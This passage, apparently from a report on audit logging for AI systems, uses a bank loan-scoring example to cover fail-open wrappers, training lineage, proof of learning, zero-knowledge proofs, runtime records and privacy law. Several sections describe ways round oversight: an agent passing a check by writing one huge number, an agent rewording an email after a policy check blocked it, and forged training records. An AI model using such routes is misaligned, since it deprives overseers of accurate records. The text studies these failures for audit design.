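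The log contained all 125,112 decisions that clients received. To check that the comparison could detect a loss, Shaw repeated the database crash with a setting that confirms entries before they are on disk. Over five runs, seven decisions that clients had already received were missing from the log, at least one in each run. The log's hash chain still passed verification because the missing entries were the newest, which left a shorter but valid chain.

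As expected, the safe order also left surplus entries in the log. These recorded 287 decisions that never reached a client and 4,548 that arrived after the two-second limit, when a client would have stopped waiting. An auditor therefore cannot take an entry as proof that the action happened. The result also covers only the faults Shaw tried, which did not include a power cut or a dishonest administrator.

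With one customer's log, the system could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99% of requests within half a second. At low load, writing the log entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision. Skipping the wait for the disk raised throughput only to 59.6 decisions a second, a smaller gain than in Beshane's prototype, because most of the time went on preparing the entry and exchanging messages with the database. A distant database would slow the system much more. When Shaw added 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction, it delivered about one decision a second.

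Entries can also disappear without any crash. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, divided an agent system into a planner that proposes actions, a policy gate that approves or refuses them, an executor that carries them out and an auditor that reviews the log. The agent cannot modify the gate, its rules or the log, which gives the design some of the tamper resistance that Anderson required. Every step had an entry when the system handled one action at a time, but the log lost 9.66% of records when two processes wrote to it at once, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Jing then made each process lock the file, write the entry in one operation and wait for the disk. This eliminated the losses in all the repeated tests, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

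A system designed to fail closed may not always do so. Jing deliberately broke parts of one such system, for instance by making the log unwritable or corrupting the rules, and measured a fail-closed rate of 87.5%.

The slowdown matters little to the bank. At 58.5 decisions a second, it could score and record a day's 10,000 applications in under three minutes, and a few hundredths of a second make no difference to someone applying for a loan. Several servers writing to one file is a bigger concern. On an ordinary day, when few applications arrive at the same instant, the bank would probably lose a far smaller percentage of records than Jing reports, but rescoring all existing customers overnight could come much closer to the conditions of Jing's test.

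### The case against failing closed

The main objection to failing closed is that a fault in the log then interrupts the service. During most of Shaw's 20-second faults, the system refused nearly everything. In a hospital that uses AI to rank emergency patients, ten minutes without rankings could do more harm than ten minutes without records. Failing closed also lets an attacker stop the service by filling the log's disk. Some developers have chosen to fail open for such reasons. Shaw cites a gateway for language models whose makers state that "observability fails open" and report that their first audit queue silently lost data in production.

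A system that fails open can still leave a record. In Shaw's system, a client set to fail open writes a gap marker to its own disk before the action runs, noting that the action went ahead without a decision. Shaw tested both settings with 17,810 calls while killing the database, the decision service or the cache. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded approval, and every fail-open call left a decision entry or a gap marker. An investigator would at least know how many calls lack a decision entry and when they occurred.

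If a wrapper fails open, someone who wants no record can try to make it fail. In Shaw's comparison of placements, an agent could get an action past the check by writing one very large number. Failing open was also the default, so it applied unless an operator changed the setting. Article 12 of the AI Act does not specify whether a system must stop when recording fails, so each operator has to choose. The choice should depend on how much a delay would harm the people affected. A bank has little reason to fail open, because a loan application can wait ten minutes. An emergency ward has a good reason to, provided that it keeps gap markers on separate storage and someone reviews them.

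### The model in a spreadsheet

Suppose the bank's gateway fails closed, writes in the right order and logs all 10,000 scores that pass through it, but branch staff also use a copy of the model that an analyst once put into a spreadsheet for testing. They run 40 scores a day there, and more when the gateway is down, so failing closed may encourage the bypass. Shaw's result does not apply here because it assumes that every call passes through the decision service.

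Even at 99.6% coverage, the missing 0.4% is not a random sample. For example, an employee might enter a borderline applicant in the spreadsheet and get a score of 480, below the cut-off of 500. Leaving out one debt raises the score to 510, so the employee submits that version through the gateway. The official log accurately records the input and score from that submission, but it doesn't include the first attempt, which would reveal the manipulation.

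The bank can configure the model's server to accept requests only from the gateway, and install an operating-system observer on the server to detect uses that bypass the gateway. Neither measure covers a copy of the model on an employee's laptop. A stronger approach is to make the consequences of a score depend on its record. If the loan software pays out money or sends a refusal letter only when it receives a signed receipt like Beshane's, a spreadsheet score has no official effect. But an employee can still use the spreadsheet, without a receipt, to tell a customer at the counter that applying is pointless. And the employee who left out the debt would still get a valid receipt for the 510.

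An auditor can't tell from the gateway's log how many scores bypass the gateway, so the auditor has to look for the other routes. The auditor asks the bank to list every copy of the model, every account that can run it and every program that uses its scores, then checks the list against what is on the bank's computers. Interviewing branch staff may be the quickest way to find the spreadsheet.

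## Recording data collection, processing and training

After finding every copy of the bank's model, an auditor still needs its lineage to learn how the bank made it. Lineage is a record that links each model version to its data, code, settings and approvals. For the disputed refusal from last March, the auditor can look up the model version in the log entry, then use the lineage to find the loans used to train that version and the person who approved its release.

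### How a wrapper builds lineage

Small programs called emitters do most of the recording. Each one runs inside a tool the engineers already use, such as the job that cleans the data, and sends an event to the log whenever that tool does something relevant. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes such a design and provides a small Python library that implements part of it. The paper is about language models, but little of the design depends on the type of model. Engineers attach the training emitter with a few lines of code. It writes an entry when training starts and ends, after each epoch (one full pass through the training data), at each evaluation, and whenever the program saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model's internal numbers at that moment).

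An auditor has to be able to connect entries from different tools. In this design, all entries have the same core fields: the time, the system and person responsible, the type of event, and stable identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. If the cleaning job records a file as "final_clean_2.csv" and the training job records the same file as "loans-v7", an auditor can't match the two entries, even if both are accurate.

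Human decisions go into the same log. Staff use a short form to record approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements, for example that a licence covers the data. They enter who made the decision, why, and which model or dataset it covers. An industry can add its own rules, such as requiring an approval entry before any deployment entry.

For one version of the loan scorer, the lineage might look like this:

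| Stage | What the entry records |
|---|---|
| Export from the loan accounts | Dataset loans-raw-7, 200,000 rows, hash of the file |
| Cleaning | Input loans-raw-7, output loans-clean-7, version of the cleaning code, rows in and out |
| Dataset approval | The risk manager's name and reasons, for loans-clean-7 |
| Training | Dataset loans-clean-7, code version, settings, random seed |
| Checkpoint | Model scorer-12 and its hash |
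| Evaluation | Accuracy on loans kept out of training |
| Release | Approval of scorer-12, or a waiver with its expiry date |

In Ojewale and colleagues' library, a dataset entry includes the row count, but the hash is optional. Without the hash, an engineer could swap the file for another with the same name and row count, and the lineage would look the same.

### What projects record in practice

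Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024), in *AuditMAI*, start from the auditor's questions. They define auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant records for answering concrete questions about a system. From work on two industrial systems, one extracting information from environmental permits and one managing health data, they derived four requirements for continuous auditing, in which software checks a system regularly:

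- identify which records matter at each stage of the system's life;
- collect them flexibly, because components use different programming languages and file formats;
- automate their collection, conversion and management;
- make them easy to analyse for people with different levels of technical knowledge.

One question on the health platform was whether the software had checked patients' consent during data collection. A tool that tracks only training runs cannot show this. Waltersdorfer and colleagues found that existing tools such as MLflow, which records the settings and results of training runs, handle flexible and automated collection well but offer little beyond the common records and analyses.

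Public code shows a similar gap. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 public machine-learning projects on GitHub and found 5,733 calls to 20 software libraries that measure or improve properties such as fairness and privacy. Of these calls, 5,120 concerned privacy and only 118 fairness. The projects did not log the resulting measurements. The missing items included differences in results between groups, the parameters that limit how much a model reveals about individuals in its training data, and SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output.

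Foalem and colleagues chose projects that already showed some concern for these principles, so the average project may log even less. A bank's internal software might log more, since regulators inspect it. The study's survey of practitioners adds little evidence because only 22 people replied, 0.8% of those invited. The gap would still matter for the loan scorer, because an evaluation entry that contains only overall accuracy can show an improvement between versions while approvals of young applicants fall.

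### What a dataset hash proves

Suppose the bank sends the regulator the hash of loans-clean-7 before training. The regulator might want to establish three things:

- the bank committed to this dataset, meaning that it fixed the contents by that date;
- the bank trained the model on this dataset;
- the bank used no other data.

The hash supports only the commitment. Computing it does not involve the model, so the bank could hash one file and train on another, or add 10,000 records bought from a data broker. The training entry in the lineage names loans-clean-7, but that is the bank's own statement. A training job that hashes the file it opens is better evidence, because someone would have to alter the job to make a false entry. But the bank controls the job, so a regulator that distrusts the bank needs evidence from the training itself.

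### Re-running parts of the training

The obvious check is to repeat the training and compare the two models. For neural networks this fails even if everyone is honest. Training changes the model's internal numbers, or weights, in many small steps, each computed from a batch of records. If *W* stands for the weights, *η* for the step size and *L* for the error on the batch, a step is

*W*ₜ₊₁ = *W*ₜ − *η*∇*L*(*W*ₜ).

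Chips introduce tiny rounding differences into each training step, and these accumulate. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) repeated a run of 200 epochs, with 390 steps each, on 50,000 small images, using the same starting weights and batches. The repeated model ended up about 95% as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. Repeating one step at a time gave an error of about 0.1% of that distance. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the error for the full run only to 57%, and made the model less accurate.

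Their method, proof of learning, therefore checks short segments:

1. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps, along with the settings, the list of records in each batch and hashes of those records.
2. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random or come with their own proof.
3. In each epoch, the verifier selects the largest changes between neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the *k* steps on the listed records.
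4. The verifier accepts a segment if the result is within a tolerance *δ* of the saved later checkpoint.

Checking the starting weights helps verify the claim that the bank used no other data, because a trainer could otherwise train on undeclared records first and present the result as a random start. In the experiments, a standard statistical test could distinguish trained weights from random ones after an average of seven training steps on one network and a single step on another.

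Saving checkpoints more often reduces how much training the verifier has to repeat, but takes more storage. Saving one checkpoint per epoch, as many developers do anyway, gave small enough errors in the tests, but checking even one segment per epoch would then mean repeating the whole training. With ten checkpoints per epoch, checking one segment per epoch means repeating only a tenth of the training, but the trainer has to store 2,000 checkpoints for a run of 200 epochs.

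*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have constructed records that pass the check using less computation than honest training. This contradicts Jia and colleagues' earlier argument that forging such a record would take at least as much. One weakness is the tolerance, because several different checkpoints can lie within *δ* of the recomputed one (*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, 2021).

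SciCheck selects segments at random after the trainer has committed to the checkpoints, so the trainer cannot know in advance which ones will be checked. If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks *n* of them, the trainer's chance of passing is at most about (1 − *s*)ⁿ. With 10% fabricated and ten segments checked, this limit is about 35%. In the experiments, between 31% and 49% of such forgeries passed, depending on the type of model. The verifier needs to check 29 segments to catch 95% of them.

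Re-running ten segments took under 1.5 seconds, but the models had at most 500,000 weights. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining, mainly because the verifier also trains a reference model. It would detect tampering confined to one segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues did not test records forged to pass re-running, so the known attacks on proof of learning may work here too.

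Their experiments also show that a log of training statistics is weak evidence by itself. They invented the last part of some runs by copying earlier statistics and adding a little noise. Given one of these runs and one genuine run, the statistical detectors ranked the invented one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, barely better than chance. The training emitter's entries on errors and accuracy would be just as easy to invent.

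### Testing a model for traces of its data

Verifiers can use proof-of-training-data methods to look for traces of the declared data in a model. A language model fits text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect fades as training continues. A verifier with the saved checkpoints can therefore test whether each one fits the data declared for the preceding segment of training better than expected by chance.

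In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) used this effect to detect missing data. They simulated trainers who left 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data out of part of a training run for GPT-2, an early language model. The test distinguished even the small removals from honest runs while examining only 1% of the training data.

Added data are harder to detect than missing data. Choi and colleagues looked for additions by checking whether the weights had changed more than the declared amount of data would explain. A trainer can hide this excess by leaving out as many declared records as it adds, which is one reason the test for missing data is useful. When Liu and Sharma (2026) compared methods in *Training Witnesses*, this approach did not reliably detect additions. A model can show every expected trace of the declared data and still have been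 trained on other data. These tests also provide little evidence of how the trainer used the data. *OVIG* (2026) notes that evidence of data use does not by itself establish that the trainer followed the declared process.

Proof of training data gives at best weak support for the bank's claim that it used loans-clean-7, because the experiments were on language models. A small model trained on tables of loans may not show the same short-lived memory.

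### Recording every update under attestation

At every training update, Liu and Sharma's system records a hash of the data batch and fingerprints of the model's state before and after the update. The fingerprint after one update must match the one before the next, which makes it difficult to insert an undeclared update between them. The system also replays a random 1% of updates to check that the declared data and program produce the recorded result.

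A verifier can then check whether a particular sample was in the training data. For a language model with 2 billion weights, recording increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Replay alone would catch a single false update only 1% of the time, but a run with 300 false updates about 95% of the time. In the tests, the system detected nearly all additions, removals and substitutions of data large enough to meaningfully corrupt a model.

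The weak point is the program that signs the record. It runs on the trainer's own computer in a deliberately obscured form, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour or extract its code. A trainer who did either could sign a false record. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the program and data it loaded, would replace this assumption with trust in the chip.

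If the cleaning code for loan data converts yearly income to monthly income, the hash of an applicant's original record will not match anything in the training record. A verifier checking whether that applicant's data was used in training has to ask about the converted version.

### Proving the training mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The bank could use one to show that its model was trained on a committed dataset without disclosing the model or the dataset.

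Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, built such a proof for XGBoost, a method widely used on tabular data, including in finance. Some of them work at the bank JPMorgan. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. For a dataset *D* and a model *M*, the proof establishes that

*C*ᴅ = Com(*D*; *ρ*), *C*ᴍ = Com(*M*; *r*) and *M* = Train(*D*).

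The regulator sees only the commitments *C*ᴅ and *C*ᴍ, which resemble hashes but include the random values *ρ* and *r* to keep the contents hidden. Repeating the training inside the proof would take a great deal of computation, so the protocol checks the finished trees instead. It follows every record through each tree, recalculates the totals at each branching point, and verifies that each split was the best available and each final value is correct.

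Melissaris and colleagues tested the protocol on data about 30,000 credit-card customers, some of whom had defaulted. For a model with 100 trees, the proof took 22 minutes over a fast local network and 38 minutes over a slower one, and the two computers exchanged 61 GB. Ordinary XGBoost can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the researchers wrote a version with fixed-precision arithmetic. Its accuracy was within 1% of the standard version's.

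The proof supports both claims about use, because if *M* is exactly what the training program produces from *D*, the bank trained on the committed dataset and added nothing to it. The proof doesn't rely on sampling, so small deviations are as visible as large ones. The current version convinces only the verifier who takes part in the exchange. A supervisor allowed to see the loan data could run the fixed-precision training itself and compare the models, so it wouldn't need the proof.

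Proving the training of neural networks takes more computation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites one system that needed 16.7 seconds to prove a computation that normally took 1.5. A faster one, zkDL, proves an update to a network with 10 million weights in under a second. At one second per update, a run as long as the one Jia and colleagues repeated would need almost 22 hours of proving. As recently as June 2026, OVIG described proofs as costly and difficult to deploy for routine large-model training.

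A "proof of training" does not necessarily link a model to a dataset. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for large language models, the training data enter the exchange only through the hidden weights. An auditor therefore has to check what the trainer committed to.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a provider first proves that its committed weights were trained on a committed dataset. Auditors can later request the result of any calculation on the data or model, with a proof that the result is correct. For example, a regulator could find out how many self-employed applicants the bank's training file contains without seeing any records.

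### The 2,000 missing applicants

Suppose the cleaning code drops every record with an empty income field. This removes 2,000 of the 200,000 past loans, including 1,400 to self-employed people. The new model then learns less about a group whose income is already hard to assess.

The cleaning entry shows 200,000 rows going in and 198,000 coming out, so the auditor can see that records were removed. The auditor can use the code version to find the rule that removed them, and the approval entry shows who accepted the dataset. But if a fault in the same job duplicates 2,000 other records, the total is still 200,000 and the row counts don't reveal the removal. The file's hash doesn't reveal it either, because any cleaning changes the hash. The bank should therefore log the identifiers of the dropped records or a hash of each record. A Merkle tree can combine the record hashes into a single value.

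The training checks help only if the bank removes records after committing to the dataset. If the bank commits to all 200,000 records and trains on 198,000, it cannot produce a valid ZKBoost proof for that commitment. Under proof of learning, the 2,000 records would be missing from the batch lists. The bank could falsely list them, but then about one record in each batch of 128 would be wrong. It is uncertain whether re-running a segment would expose this, because the smallest corruption Nguyen and colleagues tested affected 10% of the records, ten times the bank's share.

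Leaving out the entry for the original export would hide the removal. An analyst could put the income filter in the database query that creates the export, so that the first registered dataset already has 198,000 rows. Ojewale and colleagues' library records a dataset only when a developer calls the registration function, so an unregistered file leaves no trace. Every later hash would match, and a ZKBoost proof would succeed, because the bank did train on everything it declared. The auditor can find the missing applicants only by looking outside the lineage, for example by comparing the 198,000 rows with the number of loans in the bank's accounts for the same period.

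## Recording runtime inputs and outputs, and the privacy limits

The lineage shows how the bank made scorer-12, but not what the model did with one person's application. To reconstruct that, an auditor needs a runtime record from which an outsider can work out what went into the system, which version ran, what came out and what happened next.

Suppose the system computed the output *y* = *f*ᵥ(*x*, *s*), where *x* is the input, *v* is the model version and *s* is the settings, including any random seed. To reconstruct the decision, the auditor reads *x*, *v*, *s*, *y* and the consequences from the record. To replay it, the auditor runs the system again to compute *f*ᵥ(*x*, *s*) and compares the result with *y*, allowing for small numerical differences between runs. Only a replay needs a working copy of version *v*, so an auditor can still reconstruct a refusal from March if the bank has deleted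 last year's model. If the bank kept the model but not the application, the auditor can neither reconstruct the refusal nor replay it.

Replay can show some things that no record can, such as what an applicant would have scored with a different income. Replaying an agent's run can also do damage, because repeating a tool call might send a second letter or payment. Engineers can avoid this by giving the agent the recorded results of its earlier tool calls.

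### Two records of one refusal

Suppose a 41-year-old with a yearly income of €31,400 applies for €12,000 on 14 March, and the bank refuses. The wrapper might write either of these records:

| Field | Short record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Application and time | 48213, 14 March, 10:42 | 48213, 14 March, 10:42 |
| Age | – | 41 |
| Loan amount | – | €12,000 |
| Income on the form | – | €31,400 a year |
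| Income the model received | – | €218 a month |
| Conversion code | – | Version 3.4 |
| Model | – | scorer-12 and its hash |
| Score | 430 | 430 |
| Cut-off | – | 500 |
| Result | Refused | Refused |
| Review | – | Employee 117 confirmed at 14:05 |
| What followed | – | Refusal letter sent on 15 March |

The conversion code divided the annual income of €31,400 by 12 twice, giving €218 a month instead of €2,617. With the full record, an auditor can find this error, list everyone whose income went through version 3.4, and replay scorer-12 with the right figure. If the replay gives 540, the bank refused someone whose correct score was above its cut-off. With only the short record, an auditor would see 430 as a low score and have no reason to look further.

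The record must include the income both before and after conversion. If it has only the €31,400 from the form, an auditor sees a plausible figure and no fault. The €218 that the model received looks odd, but an auditor can't tell from it alone whether the applicant typed it. A gateway in front of the model captures only the €218 because the conversion happens before the request reaches it, so the decision software has to supply the original figure.

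### When an auditor can recover an action

A log can record an action without enough detail to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that notes an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. The paper uses separate measures for whether an action is recorded and how fully. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, so despite its name it measures completeness. Record fidelity is the share of required fields that an auditor can recover for each recorded action. If the bank writes the short record for all 10,000 applications, its action coverage rate is 100%, but its record fidelity is 3 fields out of 12, or 25%.

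Missing fields matter most when an auditor checks a rule. Nian and colleagues allow three results when checking a log against a rule: compliance, violation, or undecidable. They prove that if a rule needs a field and none of the relevant entries has it, the result is undecidable, however many entries the log contains. They concede that this is not a deep result, but it is useful to anyone designing a log. With the short record, an auditor can check only one of the bank's four declared limits, the one on scores. Adding age, loan amount and review makes all four decidable and takes perhaps 50 bytes per application. The method works only for rules that a program can check. Extra fields don't make it work for a rule against revealing anything that could identify a customer, because checking that rule requires judgement.

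An accurate log entry can also mislead without its context. Suppose an agent reads customer records and sends an email that an employee has approved. The log shows both actions but leaves out that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email and that the agent then reworded it. The auditor can't tell whether the email was ordinary or an attempt to get around the check. Nian and colleagues therefore also want records of retries, refusals and approvals, and of the chain of people and agents that led to each action.

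They cite Aegis, a tool some of them built, to show that such records are practical. Aegis checks each tool call before it runs and stores the tool's name, all arguments, the output, the time and the decision, which added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It records the agent that made the call, but not the whole chain behind it. Nobody has yet used the framework to audit a deployed system from start to finish, so for now it is useful only as a list of requirements.

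Little can replace a missing record. The group also tested a method in which agents write text containing hidden statistical signals that identify them. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it named the right agent only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, though other methods managed at most 4.2%. The method works only if someone builds in the signals beforehand, and it doesn't show whether an agent followed a rule.

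### What a language model or an agent adds

The loan scorer takes a fixed set of numbers. A language model takes free text, often from several sources, and usually chooses its output partly at random. Suppose the bank adds an agent that reads applicants' payslips, looks up the employer and enters the monthly income in the application. The record then needs more fields:

| Additional field | Example for the payslip agent | Question it settles |
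|---|---|---|
| System instructions, the operator's standing text for the model | "Ignore overtime pay" | Did the bank or the model decide to leave out overtime? |
| Retrieved documents | The payslip and a page of the lending manual, as the model received them | Did the model misread the page, or was the page wrong? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the random seed | Could another run have given another income? |
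| Tool calls with arguments and results | The employer lookup, and the entry of €2,617 | Did the error start in the model or in the employer database? |
| External model version | The vendor's exact version name, not "latest" | Did the vendor change the model between two applications? |
| Approvals | The employee who accepted the figure, and what was on the screen | Did the employee see the payslip or only the result? |

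Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on compliance for a recruitment system that uses another company's language model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they conclude that a firm in this position struggles to obtain the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The bank depends on the vendor for some of this information. It can log the version name returned with each answer, but it can't inspect the model itself.

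UiPath sells automation software, including a product that extracts data from documents, much like the payslip agent. According to UiPath's *Auditing LLM interactions*, the product's audit log contains the model version, the prompt, the settings and the model's raw response, but not the inputs and outputs of the processing steps before and after the model. If a later step changed €2,617 to €218, the log would still show a correct extraction. The log also leaves out details of features that distinguish the product from its competitors, so trade secrets limit the record as well.

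The published list of recorded inputs includes the file's name but not its contents, so an auditor may have to get the payslip from another system. Entries remain visible for 60 days. Customers who need them for longer, for instance to meet the AI Act's six-month minimum, have to export them. Administrators can turn off the saving of inputs and outputs entirely, so an auditor should ask for the settings history as well as the log.

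### How much storage the record takes

Storage cost is a poor reason for the bank to omit fields. If a full record, including the application form, takes 20 kB, 10,000 decisions a day take up 200 MB. Six months of records come to about 37 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Agents produce far more data, mainly because of how programs call language models. The model usually keeps nothing between calls, so the agent harness sends the whole history again each time. If each of *n* steps adds *b* bytes to the history, logging every request in full takes

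*b* + 2*b* + … + *nb* = *b* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

If each request repeats all the earlier steps and the wrapper logs it in full, a run with 50 steps of 4 kB each takes 5.1 MB, although it contains only 200 kB of unique text. At 10,000 runs a day, the log grows by 51 GB a day and reaches 9.3 TB in six months. The wrapper can instead store each piece of text once and refer to it by its hash, which takes 2 GB a day, or 366 GB in six months. The auditor then has to reassemble each request, and one lost piece leaves every request that contained it incomplete. The log must also show when the agent harness shortened the history, because otherwise the auditor will reassemble a text that the model never received.

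### The duty to keep less

A record detailed enough to reconstruct what happened also holds a large amount of personal data. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. It also forbids keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in some cases, such as when an organisation no longer needs it.

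These rules don't forbid an audit log. The GDPR permits processing that a legal obligation requires. The right to erasure doesn't apply where EU or national law requires the bank to keep the data, or where someone needs the data for a legal claim. An applicant therefore can't have the record of a refusal deleted after a month if the bank still has to keep it.

Deciding which fields are necessary is harder. Because the AI Act lists no fields for loan scoring, the bank can't cite a provision that requires it to keep a whole payslip when the agent used one line. Keeping only that line satisfies the GDPR more easily, but then an auditor couldn't check whether the agent picked the right one. If the scorer doesn't use gender, nobody needs it to reconstruct a refusal, but an auditor can't compare the treatment of men and women without it.

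Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records conflict with data minimisation. They suggest selective recording, redaction, restricted access and cryptographic commitments, but do not show which of these would leave enough detail for an audit.

### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

The two duties conflicted in a US copyright case. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and it and other newspapers later sought ChatGPT's logs as evidence that the system reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all logs, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected, citing users' requests and privacy laws around the world.

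Four months later, OpenAI had still not said whether it would keep such chats. On 13 May 2025, the court in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* ordered it to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law required deletion (Wang, 2025). Days later, the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to a summary by the law firm Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI warned that keeping logs longer, especially deleted chats, would create new data breach risks, according to the news site The Decoder.

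The order affected users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions and most companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the exceptions, which included ChatGPT Enterprise and companies with a zero-retention agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stores. Because a court can stop a company from deleting records but can't recover records the company never made, regulators who expect to need a record have to require it in advance.

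The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI agreed to retain the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites that the newspapers had named. The exception for Europe removed a legal difficulty. The GDPR's exemption for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member-state law, so OpenAI would probably have had to rely on the exemption for legal claims to keep European chats.

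By then the parties were also fighting over who could read the logs. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). He rejected OpenAI's privacy objection and upheld Wang's refusal to let the company search for the relevant chats itself. On 15 January Wang found that OpenAI had redacted the conversations in a "frankly mindboggling" manner and told it to redo the redactions and remove less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*).

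In July the newspapers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) alleges that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and had to replace 10% of the conversations in the sample, partly for that reason. It also alleges that OpenAI made tens of billions of chats unsearchable by compressing them. OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the protection of its users (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). Wang then asked both sides for a timetable of further briefs (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *openai faces discovery sanctions motion by new york times*, 2026). In early November the copyright case itself was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

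Whatever the court decides about the allegations, the bank should make its 37 GB archive searchable by applicant, model version and date, because auditors can do little with records they cannot search. A random 1% sample of the bank's decisions would give a good estimate of how often employees overturn refusals, but it would probably not include the applicant who complained.

### Keeping a record without readable content

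Redaction removes or masks part of a record. An auditor of loan scores loses very little information if the bank replaces applicants' names with code numbers, as long as it keeps the list that links the two. But masking incomes would hide the conversion error. The timing of the masking also matters. UiPath's product can mask personal data before a request reaches the language model, so the log can still match what the model received. If the bank gave the model the full text and masked only the log, an auditor could no longer reconstruct the input.

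The bank could instead store a hash of each application and delete the content. An applicant who kept a copy could then prove what the application contained, because the copy would produce the same hash. But the auditor couldn't search for strange values such as €218, and could learn nothing about applicants who kept no copy.

Hashes of guessable data also leak the data. If the log contains the hash of an income in whole euros, and nearly all incomes are below €200,000, anyone with the log can hash all 200,000 possibilities in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. Hashing the income together with the date of birth helps little. Applicants aged 18 to 75 have about 21,000 possible dates of birth, which gives 4.2 billion combinations, and a single graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes a second.

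A commitment prevents this guessing by adding a long random value *r* to the data *m* before hashing:

*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*),

where ‖ means joining the two. If *r* has 256 random bits, nobody can try all the possibilities. To open the commitment, the bank gives the auditor *r* and *m*, and the auditor recomputes *c*. The bank can't substitute a different income, because the hash would no longer match. With a separate *r* for each field, it can open the income and keep the date of birth hidden.

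The bank could also use one secret key for the whole log, which is easier to manage than millions of random values. But then equal incomes produce equal codes, and anyone who steals the key can go back to guessing incomes. Either way, the auditor depends on the bank's cooperation. If the bank says it has lost the random values for 30 awkward refusals, the auditor knows that 30 entries exist but not what they contain. Audit rules should therefore count a commitment that the bank can't open as a missing record.

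Destroying encryption keys makes it possible to erase content from a log that nobody may alter. The bank encrypts each applicant's data with a separate key and puts only the encrypted version in the log. When the retention period ends, it destroys the key. The log doesn't change, so its hashes still match, but the content is unreadable. This works only if the bank computed the hashes from the encrypted data. If it hashed the original income instead, someone could still find that income by testing guesses against the hash after the key was destroyed.

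The bank also has to find and destroy every copy of the key, including those in backups. Even then, the encrypted data remain, and someone may one day break the encryption, so a data protection authority might not accept the method as full erasure. The auditor permanently loses access to the content, and can't tell an early destruction from a routine one unless the bank logs the date and reason for each. But the auditor can read everything during the retention period, which makes key destruction a better choice for the bank than storing only hashes or commitments from the start.

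Encrypted auditing lets an auditor run a check on data without reading them. In Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, an outside service checks an agent's tool calls before they run. The system, SealCall, uses homomorphic encryption, which permits calculations on encrypted numbers:

1. A trusted controller on the user's side turns the task, the proposed call and the relevant history into a list of numbers and encrypts it.
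2. The service compares the encrypted list with encrypted examples of unsafe calls and returns encrypted similarity scores.
3. The controller decrypts the scores and blocks the call if the highest one exceeds a threshold.

SealCall reached an average F1 score of 0.840 on 1,252 calls. F1 combines the share of unsafe calls that a check catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A check that caught 84 of 100 unsafe calls and raised 16 false alarms would have the same score. In a separate test, encryption changed none of the 760 decisions compared. Comparing a call with 16 unsafe examples took 0.176 seconds, so checking 10,000 calls would take about half an hour.

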